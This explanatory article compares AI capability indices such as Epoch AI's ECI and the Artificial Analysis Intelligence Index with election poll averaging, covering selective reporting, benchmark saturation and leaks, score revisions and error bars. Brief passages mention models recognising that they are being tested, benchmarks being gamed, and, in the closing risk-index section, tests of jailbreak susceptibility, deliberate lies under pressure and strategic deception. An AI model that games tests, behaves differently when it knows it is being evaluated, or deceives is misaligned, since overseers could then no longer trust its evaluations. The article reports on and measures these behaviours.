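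Benchmark results can also make up for missing human votes on new models. Dekoninck and colleagues convert them into simulated votes: if one model answers a question correctly and another doesn't, the first wins the vote. Models score similarly on easy benchmarks, so the method first rescales the win rates to match those from human voters. With 10,000 human votes, this reduced the cost of rating a new model by up to 41%.

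None of these methods removes the bias from selective reporting. Shrinkage reduces it, but reduces real differences from the group average by the same proportion. If shrinkage keeps 75% of each difference, a bias of 0.22 falls to 0.17. But if the other developers in the group select their results in the same way, the group average is also too high, and the adjusted capability is still 0.22 too high.

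## Recency, ageing benchmarks and revised scores

Poll averagers give old polls less weight than new ones because public opinion changes. The numbers an AI model learned in training stay the same unless the developer replaces them, so a year-old score can still be a good measurement of that model. The benchmark, the testing software and the competing models do change, but most of those changes need a different correction from giving old scores less weight.

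### How poll averagers handle age

Silver Bulletin uses local polynomial regression. To estimate support on a given day, it fits a short curve to the polls around that day, counting the nearest ones most, and then does the same for the next day. The main choice is how wide a window of polls to use. This simplified example takes a weighted average instead of fitting a curve, using a weighting rule that is common in local regression:

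| Poll | Result | Weight, 21-day window | Weight, 10-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days ago | 46% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 7 days ago | 45% | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Today | 43% | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 44.3% | 43.4% |

If the polls of the next two weeks average 44%, the wide window will have missed by 0.3 points and the narrow one by 0.6. Silver Bulletin uses this kind of comparison to choose its settings, which vary by question. Shifts in presidential approval are more likely to be real, so its approval average reacts faster than its congressional average. The congressional average speeds up as Election Day approaches. The window has to be wide enough that the average doesn't jump with every odd poll, but not so wide that it is slow to reflect a real change.

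The other method models the movement of opinion directly. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), the political scientist Simon Jackman applied it to 66 polls from five organisations before the 2004 Australian election. He assumed that support follows a random walk, in which each day's support equals the previous day's plus a small random shock. He treated each poll as the sum of support on its date, the organisation's house effect and sampling error. Engineers use the same approach, the Kalman filter, to track moving objects from noisy readings.

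One update is easy to do by hand. Suppose the current estimate is 50% with a variance of 4, and a new poll finds 53% with a variance of 9. Each number gets a weight of one over its variance:

(50/4 + 53/9) / (1/4 + 1/9) = 50.9.

If opinion may have drifted since the estimate, by an amount with a variance of 1, the estimate's variance rises to 5 before the new poll arrives:

(50/5 + 53/9) / (1/5 + 1/9) = 51.1.

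After a long gap without polls, the drift might have a variance of 6, and the estimate would be 51.6. With no drift, the age of the old polls makes no difference.

### What changes in AI evaluation

For a model with fixed weights, the drift is zero. Its old scores should keep their full weight, as they do in the ECI. The other changes need different treatment:

| What changes | What to do with the old scores |
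|---|---|
| The benchmark becomes too easy | Keep them for weaker models, and retire the test for leading ones |
| The benchmark's answers leak | Keep them for models trained before the leak, and drop or down-weight later models' scores |
| The harness or the AI judge | Regrade stored answers, or rerun some models both ways |
| A hosted service, under the same name | Rerun the test, and down-weight old scores until then |
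| The frontier, meaning the best model available | Model it as a trend |

### Saturated benchmarks

A saturated benchmark's old scores are still correct, but new ones reveal little about the differences between leading models. The ECI's curves account for this, but an average with fixed weights doesn't. If a test has a weight of 10% and all the leading models score between 94% and 96%, it adds at most 0.2 points to the difference between any two of them.

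Benchmarks can saturate quickly. When research-level physics problems from CritPt entered the Intelligence Index in January 2026, the leading model, GPT-5.2, solved 11.5% of them, according to VentureBeat. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of the 40 hardest problems in the second version, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because the new version revises the problems and lets models run code.

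In mid-2026, an analyst who writes on Substack as datamager forecast when each test in the index would saturate, meaning that the top models' expected score would pass 90%. GPQA Diamond had already saturated. The analyst expected Terminal-Bench 2.1 to saturate around October, CritPt and a test of reading long documents in early 2027, and two others after 2028. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had removed or replaced all six. The forecasts may still have been right about saturation, because the company also wanted tests that were more realistic and harder to game.

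The same analyst proposes a replacement rule that suits any index of this kind. The index should always contain at least three tests that are harder than the frontier, no test should provide more than 40% of the measurement, and any test expected to saturate within six months should be replaced.

### Leaked questions and private tests

Pollsters give recent data more weight, but when a benchmark's answers leak, the older scores are more trustworthy. A model trained before the leak can't have learned the answers, so its score is unaffected, while scores for newer models are suspect. An averager who knows the date of the leak can treat the test as two benchmarks, one before and one after. The date is often unknown, and then the only safe course is to drop the suspect scores and see how the average changes.

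Zhu's study of AI prices compared results with and without the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the estimated yearly change in quality-adjusted prices moved by 0.49 log points. That shift is two-thirds the size of the paper's main estimate, a fall of 0.73 log points, or about 52%, a year. The trend moved because removing the benchmarks changed the distances between models. An index builder who checks only whether the ranking is stable would miss this and could publish a badly wrong rate of progress.

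Private test sets prevent most leaks, and Artificial Analysis has moved towards them quickly. Going by the published weights, tests with private questions or answers made up 18% of its Intelligence Index in June 2026, 40% in early September, 45% later that month and 60% from the end of October. Artificial Analysis has also published a public subset of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, calibrated so that current models score about the same on the public and private questions. If later models did better on the public questions, the gap would directly measure leakage.

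Results from different evaluators are harder to combine when one company keeps a test's questions secret. Nobody else can run that test, so it provides no overlap for estimating house effects. The model's host also receives the questions during testing, so their secrecy depends on what the host does with them.

### Harnesses and judges

Limits in old test harnesses can lower new models' scores. Until June 2026, the Intelligence Index used a version of Terminal-Bench that stopped a model after 100 rounds of work. Artificial Analysis notes that this was the limit models actually reached. The replacement version allows 250 rounds. The grader for SciCode, a scientific programming test, stopped any program after 60 seconds, so it failed some correct but slow code. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds in September and regraded the results.

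Regrading is the easier remedy, because the evaluator only has to mark stored answers again. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests, and the index values of most evaluated models changed by less than a point. The largest change was an increase of 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2.

A new harness requires new runs. The evaluator can run a few models under both harnesses and treat the difference in scores like a house effect between two pollsters. This works only if the tasks stay the same. In September, Artificial Analysis changed Terminal-Bench's tasks and harness at the same time, so readers can't tell from the published scores how much of the difference came from each change.

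Anyone can rerun a model with downloadable weights years later, whereas pollsters can't go back and interview the public of August 2004 again. Models available only through a company's service are less dependable for reruns. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 as the leading model in its index and noted that the model was no longer available.

### Services that change under one name

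Companies sometimes sell a new version under an old name. Epoch AI lists such versions separately, and they can differ by several ECI points:

| Name | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024: 130.0 | October 2024: 134.3 | +4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024: 127.2 | September 2024: 132.7 | +5.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023: 126.2 | June 2023: 121.9 | −4.3 |

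The error bars on these figures are wide, and those of the two GPT-4 versions overlap. Still, averaging both versions under one name would mix two models, so dated versions should count as separate models.

If a service may have changed without a new date, its old scores should lose weight with age. The random-walk update applies directly, though the fit is slightly awkward because opinion drifts gradually, whereas a service changes all at once when the company swaps the model. If a rerun shows a clear jump, the averager should discard the earlier scores instead of just reducing their weight over time.

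Detecting a jump in scores takes many questions. Jackman calculated that a pollster needs about 65,000 respondents in each of two polls for a 95% chance of detecting a 1-point change, and about 4,000 for a 4-point change. Evaluators need fewer questions because they can ask the same ones in both runs. If one answer in ten switches between right and wrong from one run to the next, about 800 questions give the same chance of detecting a 4-point change, but GPQA Diamond has only about 200.

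### The frontier

The answer to a question such as "how good are the best models now?" changes over time. In Epoch AI's data, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the best model tested three months ago scored 160 and a new one scores 162, the new model sets a record but is below the 163.5 expected from the trend.

A plain random walk would lag here because it treats rises and falls as equally likely. The averager should add a steady upward trend, estimated from past releases, including models that no longer lead, and allow for the fact that the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. A change to the scale can distort the trend, and index publishers handle such changes in three different ways.

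### Starting a new scale

The Intelligence Index replaces tests and recalculates. With version 4.0, in January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped three tests that leading models had mastered (MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench), and the top score fell from 73 to 50, VentureBeat reported. Eight more versions followed by November:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
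| 4.1 | 16 June | Harder versions of three tests; IFBench removed | Saturation, and more emphasis on agents |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New AI graders; updated τ³-Bench Banking | More reliable grading |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added; GPQA Diamond removed | Saturation, realism and gaming |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0; AutomationBench-AA replaces τ³-Bench Banking | Saturation, realism and gaming |
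| 4.3.1 | September | New AI judges for paired comparisons | Move to current models |
| 4.3.2 | September | New method of fitting Elo ratings | Part of upgrades to two tests |
| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond added; four tests removed | Harder tests, most of the weight on private ones |
| 5.0.1 | November | CritPt regraded | More reliable grading |

In September, Artificial Analysis explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several big model launches, but then decided that frontier models were advancing too fast to wait for version 5.

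The same models have very different scores in different versions. The first column in this table comes from a July article by Artificial Analysis (2026) and the second from the announcement of version 4.3 by Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 |

A reader can't convert scores between versions by subtracting a constant, because the change differs from model to model. For example, Claude Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 3 points to 6. Anyone who remembered Claude Fable 5 at 60 and saw a new model at 53 in September would have thought the new model was worse, when it was 3 points better than Claude Fable 5 on the same version.

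Version 5 widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The new tests may well have exposed a weakness that the old ones did not, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science and the best model scored 63%. But a chart that joined the two versions would make the gap appear to grow that much in a single day.

### Refitting everything

The ECI has a continuous scale, but new results for some models can move the values of others, as Epoch AI warns. Two of its published tables show by how much. The earlier one, from Epoch AI's analysis of whether progress had sped up, covers models up to December 2025, and the later one runs into August 2026:

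| Model | Earlier table | Later table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.44 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.44 | 95.96 | +4.52 |

Gemini 3 Pro went from 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to slightly behind it. All four changes are well inside the earlier table's 90% intervals, so the revisions are no larger than expected given the stated uncertainty. The tables don't show how much of the revisions came from new results and how much from any changes in Epoch's method.

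The two anchor models' scores are fixed, so new results for either one can change other models' scores. Suppose new results show that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 5% smaller than the earlier fit implied. The published gap between them stays at 20 points by definition, so every other gap grows by a factor of 20/19. A model at 170 rises to 172.1, even though there are no new results for it.

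Poll averages get revised in the same way. Jackman's estimate for any day in August also draws on polls from September and October and on the election result.

### Freezing old values and linking new ones

School examiners face a similar problem when they write a new test every year. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, repeats some questions whose difficulty is already known, so that scores on each new test can be put on the old scale.

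Datamager applied this idea to the Intelligence Index, using old leaderboards recovered from the Internet Archive. Benchmark questions leak, so this version uses models as the fixed points instead. Once a model has a value, that value doesn't change. The known models' scores on a new benchmark determine its difficulty, and new models' scores on that benchmark then determine their values. OpenAI's o1 is set at 1,200, GPT-5 scores 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,900. Over about the same period, the top score in the published index fell from 69 to 61.

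This is one analyst's exercise, and the code was not public when the post appeared. The post reports that adding benchmarks changed old values by exactly zero, which follows from the design and is not evidence of accuracy. A better test remeasured the old models on a new set of benchmarks and gave values within 1% of the originals. By contrast, a version change had moved the published index by about 30% on average.

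Artificial Analysis has since reached a similar conclusion. Alongside version 5, it launched a Progress Index, estimated with item response theory, which it describes as one scale that stays consistent over time. Its *AI Trends* page now uses the Progress Index for charts over time and still uses the Intelligence Index to compare current models.

### Who is misled

The invented models show how the policies differ. Suppose an independent tester finally runs Model A on the hard benchmark, and it scores 37.8%, not the predicted 50%. The first two columns below show an index that drops the easy benchmark at this point and switches to the hard one. The others show capabilities from the fitted curves, with equal slopes and every score counting equally:

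| Model | Reset: before | Reset: after | Refit: before | Refit: after | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.8 | 37.8 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| B | 88.1 | 62.2 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| C | 73.1 | 37.8 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

A reset misleads people who compare scores from different dates. Model B seems to have lost 26 points, and a company or regulator that had set a threshold of 60 would now find one model above it instead of three.

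A refit misleads people who store or quote old values. B's and C's values both moved by 0.08 without any new results, because A's poor score raised the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty, which made B's and C's scores on it more impressive. Someone who compared B's old value with A's new one would get the wrong gap.

Freezing scores misleads people who compare old models with new ones, because an old model keeps a score that the evidence no longer supports. The problem is worst if the publisher freezes scores at launch, when selective reporting has its largest effect. Errors also build up along the chain that links generations of tests. If each link adds an independent error of 20 points, four links add a combined error of 40.

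Refitting makes the best use of the evidence, so it is best for measuring progress, as long as readers can tell the versions apart. A reset index is fine for someone choosing a model today. Freezing suits contracts and regulations, which need a number that won't change later.

### A rule for publishing revisions

Some publishers already do parts of this well. The announcement of version 4.1.1 gave the typical change, the largest change and the reason. Version 5's announcement gave the open-weight gap on both the old and the new scale. A full rule would be:

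1. Put a version number and a date on every value, including those in charts and downloads.
2. Keep every old table available, so that nobody has to recover it from an archive.
3. When the method or the tests change, publish both the old and the new values for the same models, with the median change, the largest change and any change of order near the top.
4. Separate the causes by making the changes one at a time: new results first, then regrading, then new tests and weights.
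5. Calculate any trend from a single version, and recalculate the whole trend after each revision.
6. Announce planned changes in advance, but correct outright errors immediately and label them as corrections.

Users of an index also need to track the dates and versions of its scores. Raschka, who shows Intelligence Index scores in an online gallery, stores the date of each download. The update checks the index version and the exact model name before it changes any score. It stops if anything fails, so old and new results can't be mixed unnoticed.

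## Error bars and checks against outside evidence

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Pollsters also publish margins of error, which statisticians have checked against election results and found to be much too narrow.

### The stated margin and the real error

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level American elections between 1998 and 2014. It used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when few voters still change their minds. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins imply.

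| Race | Typical error (points) | Error expected from sampling alone | Polls whose 95% margin contained the result | Average error shared by all polls of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President, by state | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

The stated margins cover only random variation in who was sampled, and the last column shows what they leave out. Polls of one race tend to miss in the same direction, because firms struggle to reach the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote. The direction changes from race to race, so the errors were centred on zero across all the elections.

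Doubling every stated margin would be a poor fix because bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, so a huge online poll can have a tiny margin and still be badly wrong. When a reader pointed this out, Andrew Gelman, one of the study's four researchers, agreed in a comment under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, that the factor of two is not a general rule. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) proposes a total margin based on the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias, using the worst plausible case. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so if its bias could be as large as 3 points, the total is √(1.6² + 3²) = 3.4 points. With 100,000 people the total is still 3.0 points.

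Some of the measured error may be real change in opinion. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, let support drift from day to day, as Jackman did, and used the election result to fix where the drift ended. They estimate that the earlier method, which assumes a straight-line trend, made the shared errors about 10% too extreme in presidential races and 25% too extreme in Senate races. In Pennsylvania in 2008, many early polls had the Republican doing well, and opinion then swung. As Tierney and Volfovsky added more of the early polls, a method that assumes constant opinion found that the polls had overstated Republican support, while the straight-line method found that they had overstated Democratic support. The estimate from the model with drift stayed steady as these polls were added.

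The correction reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tierney and Volfovsky still found that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

### Why averaging doesn't help

A poll's result is the truth, plus an error that all the polls share, plus an error of its own. Averaging n polls shrinks only the last part:

variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance / n.

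Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 3 points and the individual errors 4 points. The polls differ from one another only by their individual errors, so an averager who judges accuracy from the scatter of the polls sees the middle column of this table:

| Polls in the average | Error implied by the scatter | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
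| 100 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

With 16 polls the real error is three times the apparent one, and no number of further polls will bring it below 3.

The Senate figures give a rough estimate, from real data, of how much averaging polls reduces error. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, an average size of 2.1 points means a standard deviation of about 2.6. The total error is 3.7, which leaves about 2.6 for each poll's own error, because variances add. Averaging ten polls therefore cuts the error from 3.7 points to about 2.8. If the ten polls' errors were independent, it would fall to 1.2.

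Averaging may be getting less useful. A newer study of 6,375 polls in 318 Senate races from 1990 to 2022, which one of its researchers described in another comment under *Survey Statistics*, found a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors. More uniform errors are harder to average away. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) adds that the size of the shared error determines how much a forecaster can rely on polls compared with other evidence. An AI index also needs other evidence, because averaging does not reliably remove shared errors.

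### What the ECI's interval covers

Epoch AI's fit produces thousands of sets of plausible values, each with a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Epoch AI reports each model's average capability across these sets, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A model gets a wide interval if it has few scores, or if its benchmarks are erratic or have uncertain difficulties.

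The formula treats each score's distance from the curve as an independent error, so the interval leaves out errors shared across a model's scores, which matter most. If a benchmark gives every model too high a score, the fit corrects for this by estimating a lower difficulty for the benchmark. But if a developer has trained its model on tasks like those in the benchmarks, many of that model's scores will be too high at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can lead it to overestimate some models. Selective reporting also raises several of a model's scores together, and a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested may do the same.

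Claude Fable 5's interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. If errors common to all its scores also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the total is 2.8, and the interval widens to roughly 158 to 167. Nobody has measured these shared errors, so both the 2 points used here and an assumption of zero are guesses.

Model A and Model B show what this does to a ranking. Suppose each score has an error of 0.3 in log-odds and the benchmarks' difficulties are known exactly. Counting only independent scores, A has one, which puts it at 1.5, and B has two, which put it at 2.0. The chance that B is really better is:

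| Independent scores | No shared error | Shared error of 0.3 for each model |
|---|---|---|
| A has one, B has two | 91% | 81% |
| 25 each | over 99.9% | 88% |

When benchmarks share error, adding more of them can't raise the figure above 88%. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that a constant bias cancels out when someone tracks changes in support over time. Likewise, the effects of a developer's habits partly cancel out when an index compares two models from that developer, so these comparisons should be more reliable than comparisons between companies.

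Readers also misuse intervals when they compare two models. If one model is at 160 and another at 165, each with a standard deviation of 2 and independent errors, their 90% intervals overlap, but there is about a 96% chance that the second is better. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Under the same assumptions, there would be about a 76% chance that Astra is better. Epoch could calculate these probabilities properly from its sets of plausible values, which also account for errors in the difficulty estimates that affect both models.

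The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about the scale itself, including Epoch AI's premise that equal gains are equally impressive. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions set the ECI's units, as they do for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. This matters much more for claims about how fast AI is improving than for rankings.

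### Predicting scores the index hasn't seen

An index builder can hide some benchmarks and predict their results, which is the closest available equivalent to checking a poll average against an election. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions and Lin and Lin's rankings both held up fairly well in such tests.

These tests show that an index predicts scores on other benchmarks like those already in its table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which this would happen. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a better model is better even at tasks nobody has thought of. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. An index would predict hidden benchmarks equally well in both worlds, but it would predict performance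 on work that no developer had targeted only in the deep world.

Epoch AI suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Also, benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract the most attention, so a list of surprising failures wouldn't be a fair sample.

Hidden scores can also test the error bars. An index builder can predict a 90% range for each hidden score and count how many scores land inside, much as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did with polls. A check of this kind on a four-skill extension of the ECI found that its ranges were somewhat too wide. That is reassuring about the score predictions, but it doesn't show that the intervals for capability are wide enough, because an error shared by all of a model's published scores raises the predictions and the hidden scores together.

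### Agreement with other indices

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, built a second index without Epoch's numbers. They collected 923,158 records covering 30 benchmarks and 343 models, mostly from public releases, and ran five models themselves on six benchmarks. They then fitted the one-parameter version of item response theory to results on individual tasks, keeping each model's best harness on each benchmark. Across the 74 models in both indices, the rank correlation with the ECI was 0.84, which means the two put roughly 82 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order. The correlation was 0.85 for coding and 0.84 for mathematics.

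This is weaker evidence than it looks because the two indices share tests. Messier includes OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam and METR's tasks, and the ECI has also used all of these. Two poll averages that collect the same polls will agree even if the polls are wrong. The comparison does show that Epoch's ranking doesn't depend much on its formula or on the exact choice of benchmarks.

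Sparse data over a long period also produce higher correlations, Epoch AI notes, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. By the standard formula for this effect, a correlation of 0.84 over the whole range of models falls to about 0.46 within a group that has a third of the spread. A buyer choosing among this month's leading models is comparing models within such a narrow group.

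A rank correlation also can't detect that scores are too high or too low overall. HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal tasks in Messier, counts an attempt as successful only if it passes every check, and 0.17% of attempts did. When Krsteski and colleagues gave partial credit, the average score rose to 29.27%, but the five models kept almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.975.

### Agreement with people's votes

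Human votes are more independent of the ECI, because Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style benchmarks, as its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Benchmark results still contain information about votes, which is why Dekoninck and colleagues' simulated votes worked, but voters also reward style and tone, which most benchmarks ignore. Strong agreement between votes and an index would therefore be reassuring, but weak agreement could mean either that one of them was wrong or that they measure different things.

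Researchers have started to use votes as a secondary measure. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that test AI models and measured how far the models lagged behind the best available. They used the ECI as the main scale, with Arena's vote-based ratings and the Intelligence Index as alternatives. The median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points behind. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with an ECI value, the median was 3.52 points.

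The difference between those two medians is larger than the width of Claude Fable 5's interval, so researchers' assumptions about missing dates and their choice of papers can matter more than the error bars. Including more papers also doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of errors in the index. If a thousand papers test the same popular model, an error in that model's ECI appears a thousand times and doesn't average out.

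### Agreement with METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are an attractive check because their unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task, is easy to understand. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year. At 5 points per doubling, the highest ECI should rise by about 17 points a year. It has risen by about 14 a year since September 2024, so the relation has held up reasonably well.

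The two measures aren't independent, however, because the ECI uses METR's results as an input. Epoch could fix this by refitting the index without METR before comparing them. The two measures also have few models in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted time horizons from one benchmark at a time, which worked less well than the combined index, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.62. Some single benchmarks did better, but each shared at most 13 models with METR, so their better results were probably noise.

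METR itself is finding capabilities harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Calibrating fifty tasks of that length by timing three people on each would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work.

METR also added tasks that require judgement, where models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on tasks that a computer can check, and benchmarks favour the same tasks, so an index made of benchmarks probably overstates how good models are at other tasks.

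### Performance on real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In February, another Epoch researcher had tried to give AI his own tasks, and it failed all of them.

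The ECI ordered the models well, since those two models also had its two highest scores in Lee's comparison. But its scores can't show whether a model is good enough for a job. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the ECI. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark results differ from performance at work partly because benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them.

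These tests come from one small employer, which also publishes the index, so they need repeating elsewhere. Messier's data support the same conclusion. Krsteski and colleagues calculated a frontier score for several kinds of task by taking the best result on each task from any model and harness. The score was 0.97 for function calling, in which a model picks and runs software tools, 0.80 for programming, and 0.57 for office work such as legal and clinical tasks. A single model would score lower than 0.57 on office work, because the best results on different tasks can come from different models.

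### Whether one number is enough

An older version of the ECI lists a separate capability for each thinking setting. The table below shows all eight entries that have a capability between 138.0 and 138.6 and a score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The data come from Epoch AI.

| Model | ECI | Score on OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 138.57 | 73% |
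| o3-mini (medium) | 138.58 | 64% |
| Grok 3 | 138.07 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 138.04 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16k thinking) | 138.29 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 138.36 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.59 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.07 | 36% |

These models' scores range over 37 points, but they would differ only by noise if one number described the models. All four Claude models score below all four others, which would happen 1 time in 70 if the developer made no difference. Only one of the Claude entries has a thinking label, so part of the gap may come from settings that matter more for mathematics than for other tests.

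Epoch AI found the same pattern in the whole table with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation among models. It used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first sum gave positive weight to every benchmark and explained about half the variation. The second explained only slightly more variation than it would in random data. It gave high weights to tests of computer use and agentic work, and negative weights to a video test and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values on the second sum were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

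The difference matters to anyone with a particular use in mind. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the ECI but trails it by 3 (164 to 167) on a version limited to software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version.

The four-skill extension of the ECI gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, and every benchmark a positive weight for each ability. Its test-takers include groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. A single number can't describe how leading models compare with people, because the models are above every group of people on scientific knowledge but still below the experts on puzzles.

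This version predicted left-out scores better than a single number did, by about 30 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the extra abilities are real. But the average test-taker had only about six scores from which to estimate four abilities, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. Nobody had tested a leading model on the benchmarks that define the fourth ability, so the estimates of that ability for leading models come from the assumptions.

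An index can also fail to measure how reliable a model is. A model with a 97% chance of getting an easy task right on each try will get five in a row right only 86% of the time, if the tries are independent. The second figure matters to someone who wants a model to do the same job every day, but the ECI, which takes a model's best score across settings, is closer to the first.

### How far one dimension goes

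A single number per model still explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. The original ECI curves explained 71% to 81% of the variation on well-covered benchmarks, and one factor explained at least 78% in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's complete blocks. Epoch AI's figure of about half is lower partly because its table had gaps and more noise, which adds variation that no component should explain. Epoch AI also found that even benchmarks from different categories rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.68.

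The single number is a good summary when models are far apart, but it gets worse as they get closer together. A model 15 ECI points ahead of another will probably be better at nearly everything, but if the lead is only 2 points, the developers' priorities can easily reverse the order on a given task. There isn't enough data yet to reliably estimate four abilities for every model. Most readers would get more from one index, a few narrower ones for fields with plenty of benchmarks, and a list of the benchmarks where each model's score differs most from its predicted score.

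### What an index should report

1. The sources of error that the interval covers, with a separate allowance for errors that all of a model's scores share.
2. The share of hidden scores that fall inside their predicted 90% ranges, with separate figures for leading models and for scores published after the fit.
3. For each pair of neighbouring models, the probability that the higher one is really better.
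4. The ranking after leaving out each evaluator and each family of benchmarks in turn.
5. Agreement with measures that are not inputs to the index, with the number of models in common and a separate figure for models released in the past year.
6. Each model's largest departures from its predicted scores, grouped by skill.
7. Results on work that people have also done, judged by the same standard.
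8. How often the leading models get the same task right every time.

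## Building a risk index

Several organisations publish indices of how dangerous AI models are, or of how carefully companies handle the dangers. These indices have the same problems with evaluators, missing results and ageing tests as capability indices. Their builders must also decide how to combine different dangers into one number. Poll averagers have no rule for this, because all the polls in an average measure the same thing.

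### How four organisations do it

The simplest index is the Risk Index, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, launched in late 2025. The center runs six tests on each model itself and publishes the plain average on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

| Test | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Useful answers to biology questions that could help an attacker |
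| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | Deliberately false answers under pressure |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 33.6. That average could come from six scores near 34, or from one score of 100 and five of about 20. None of the six tests measures hacking ability, so a model could become far better at breaking into computers without any change in its Risk Index.

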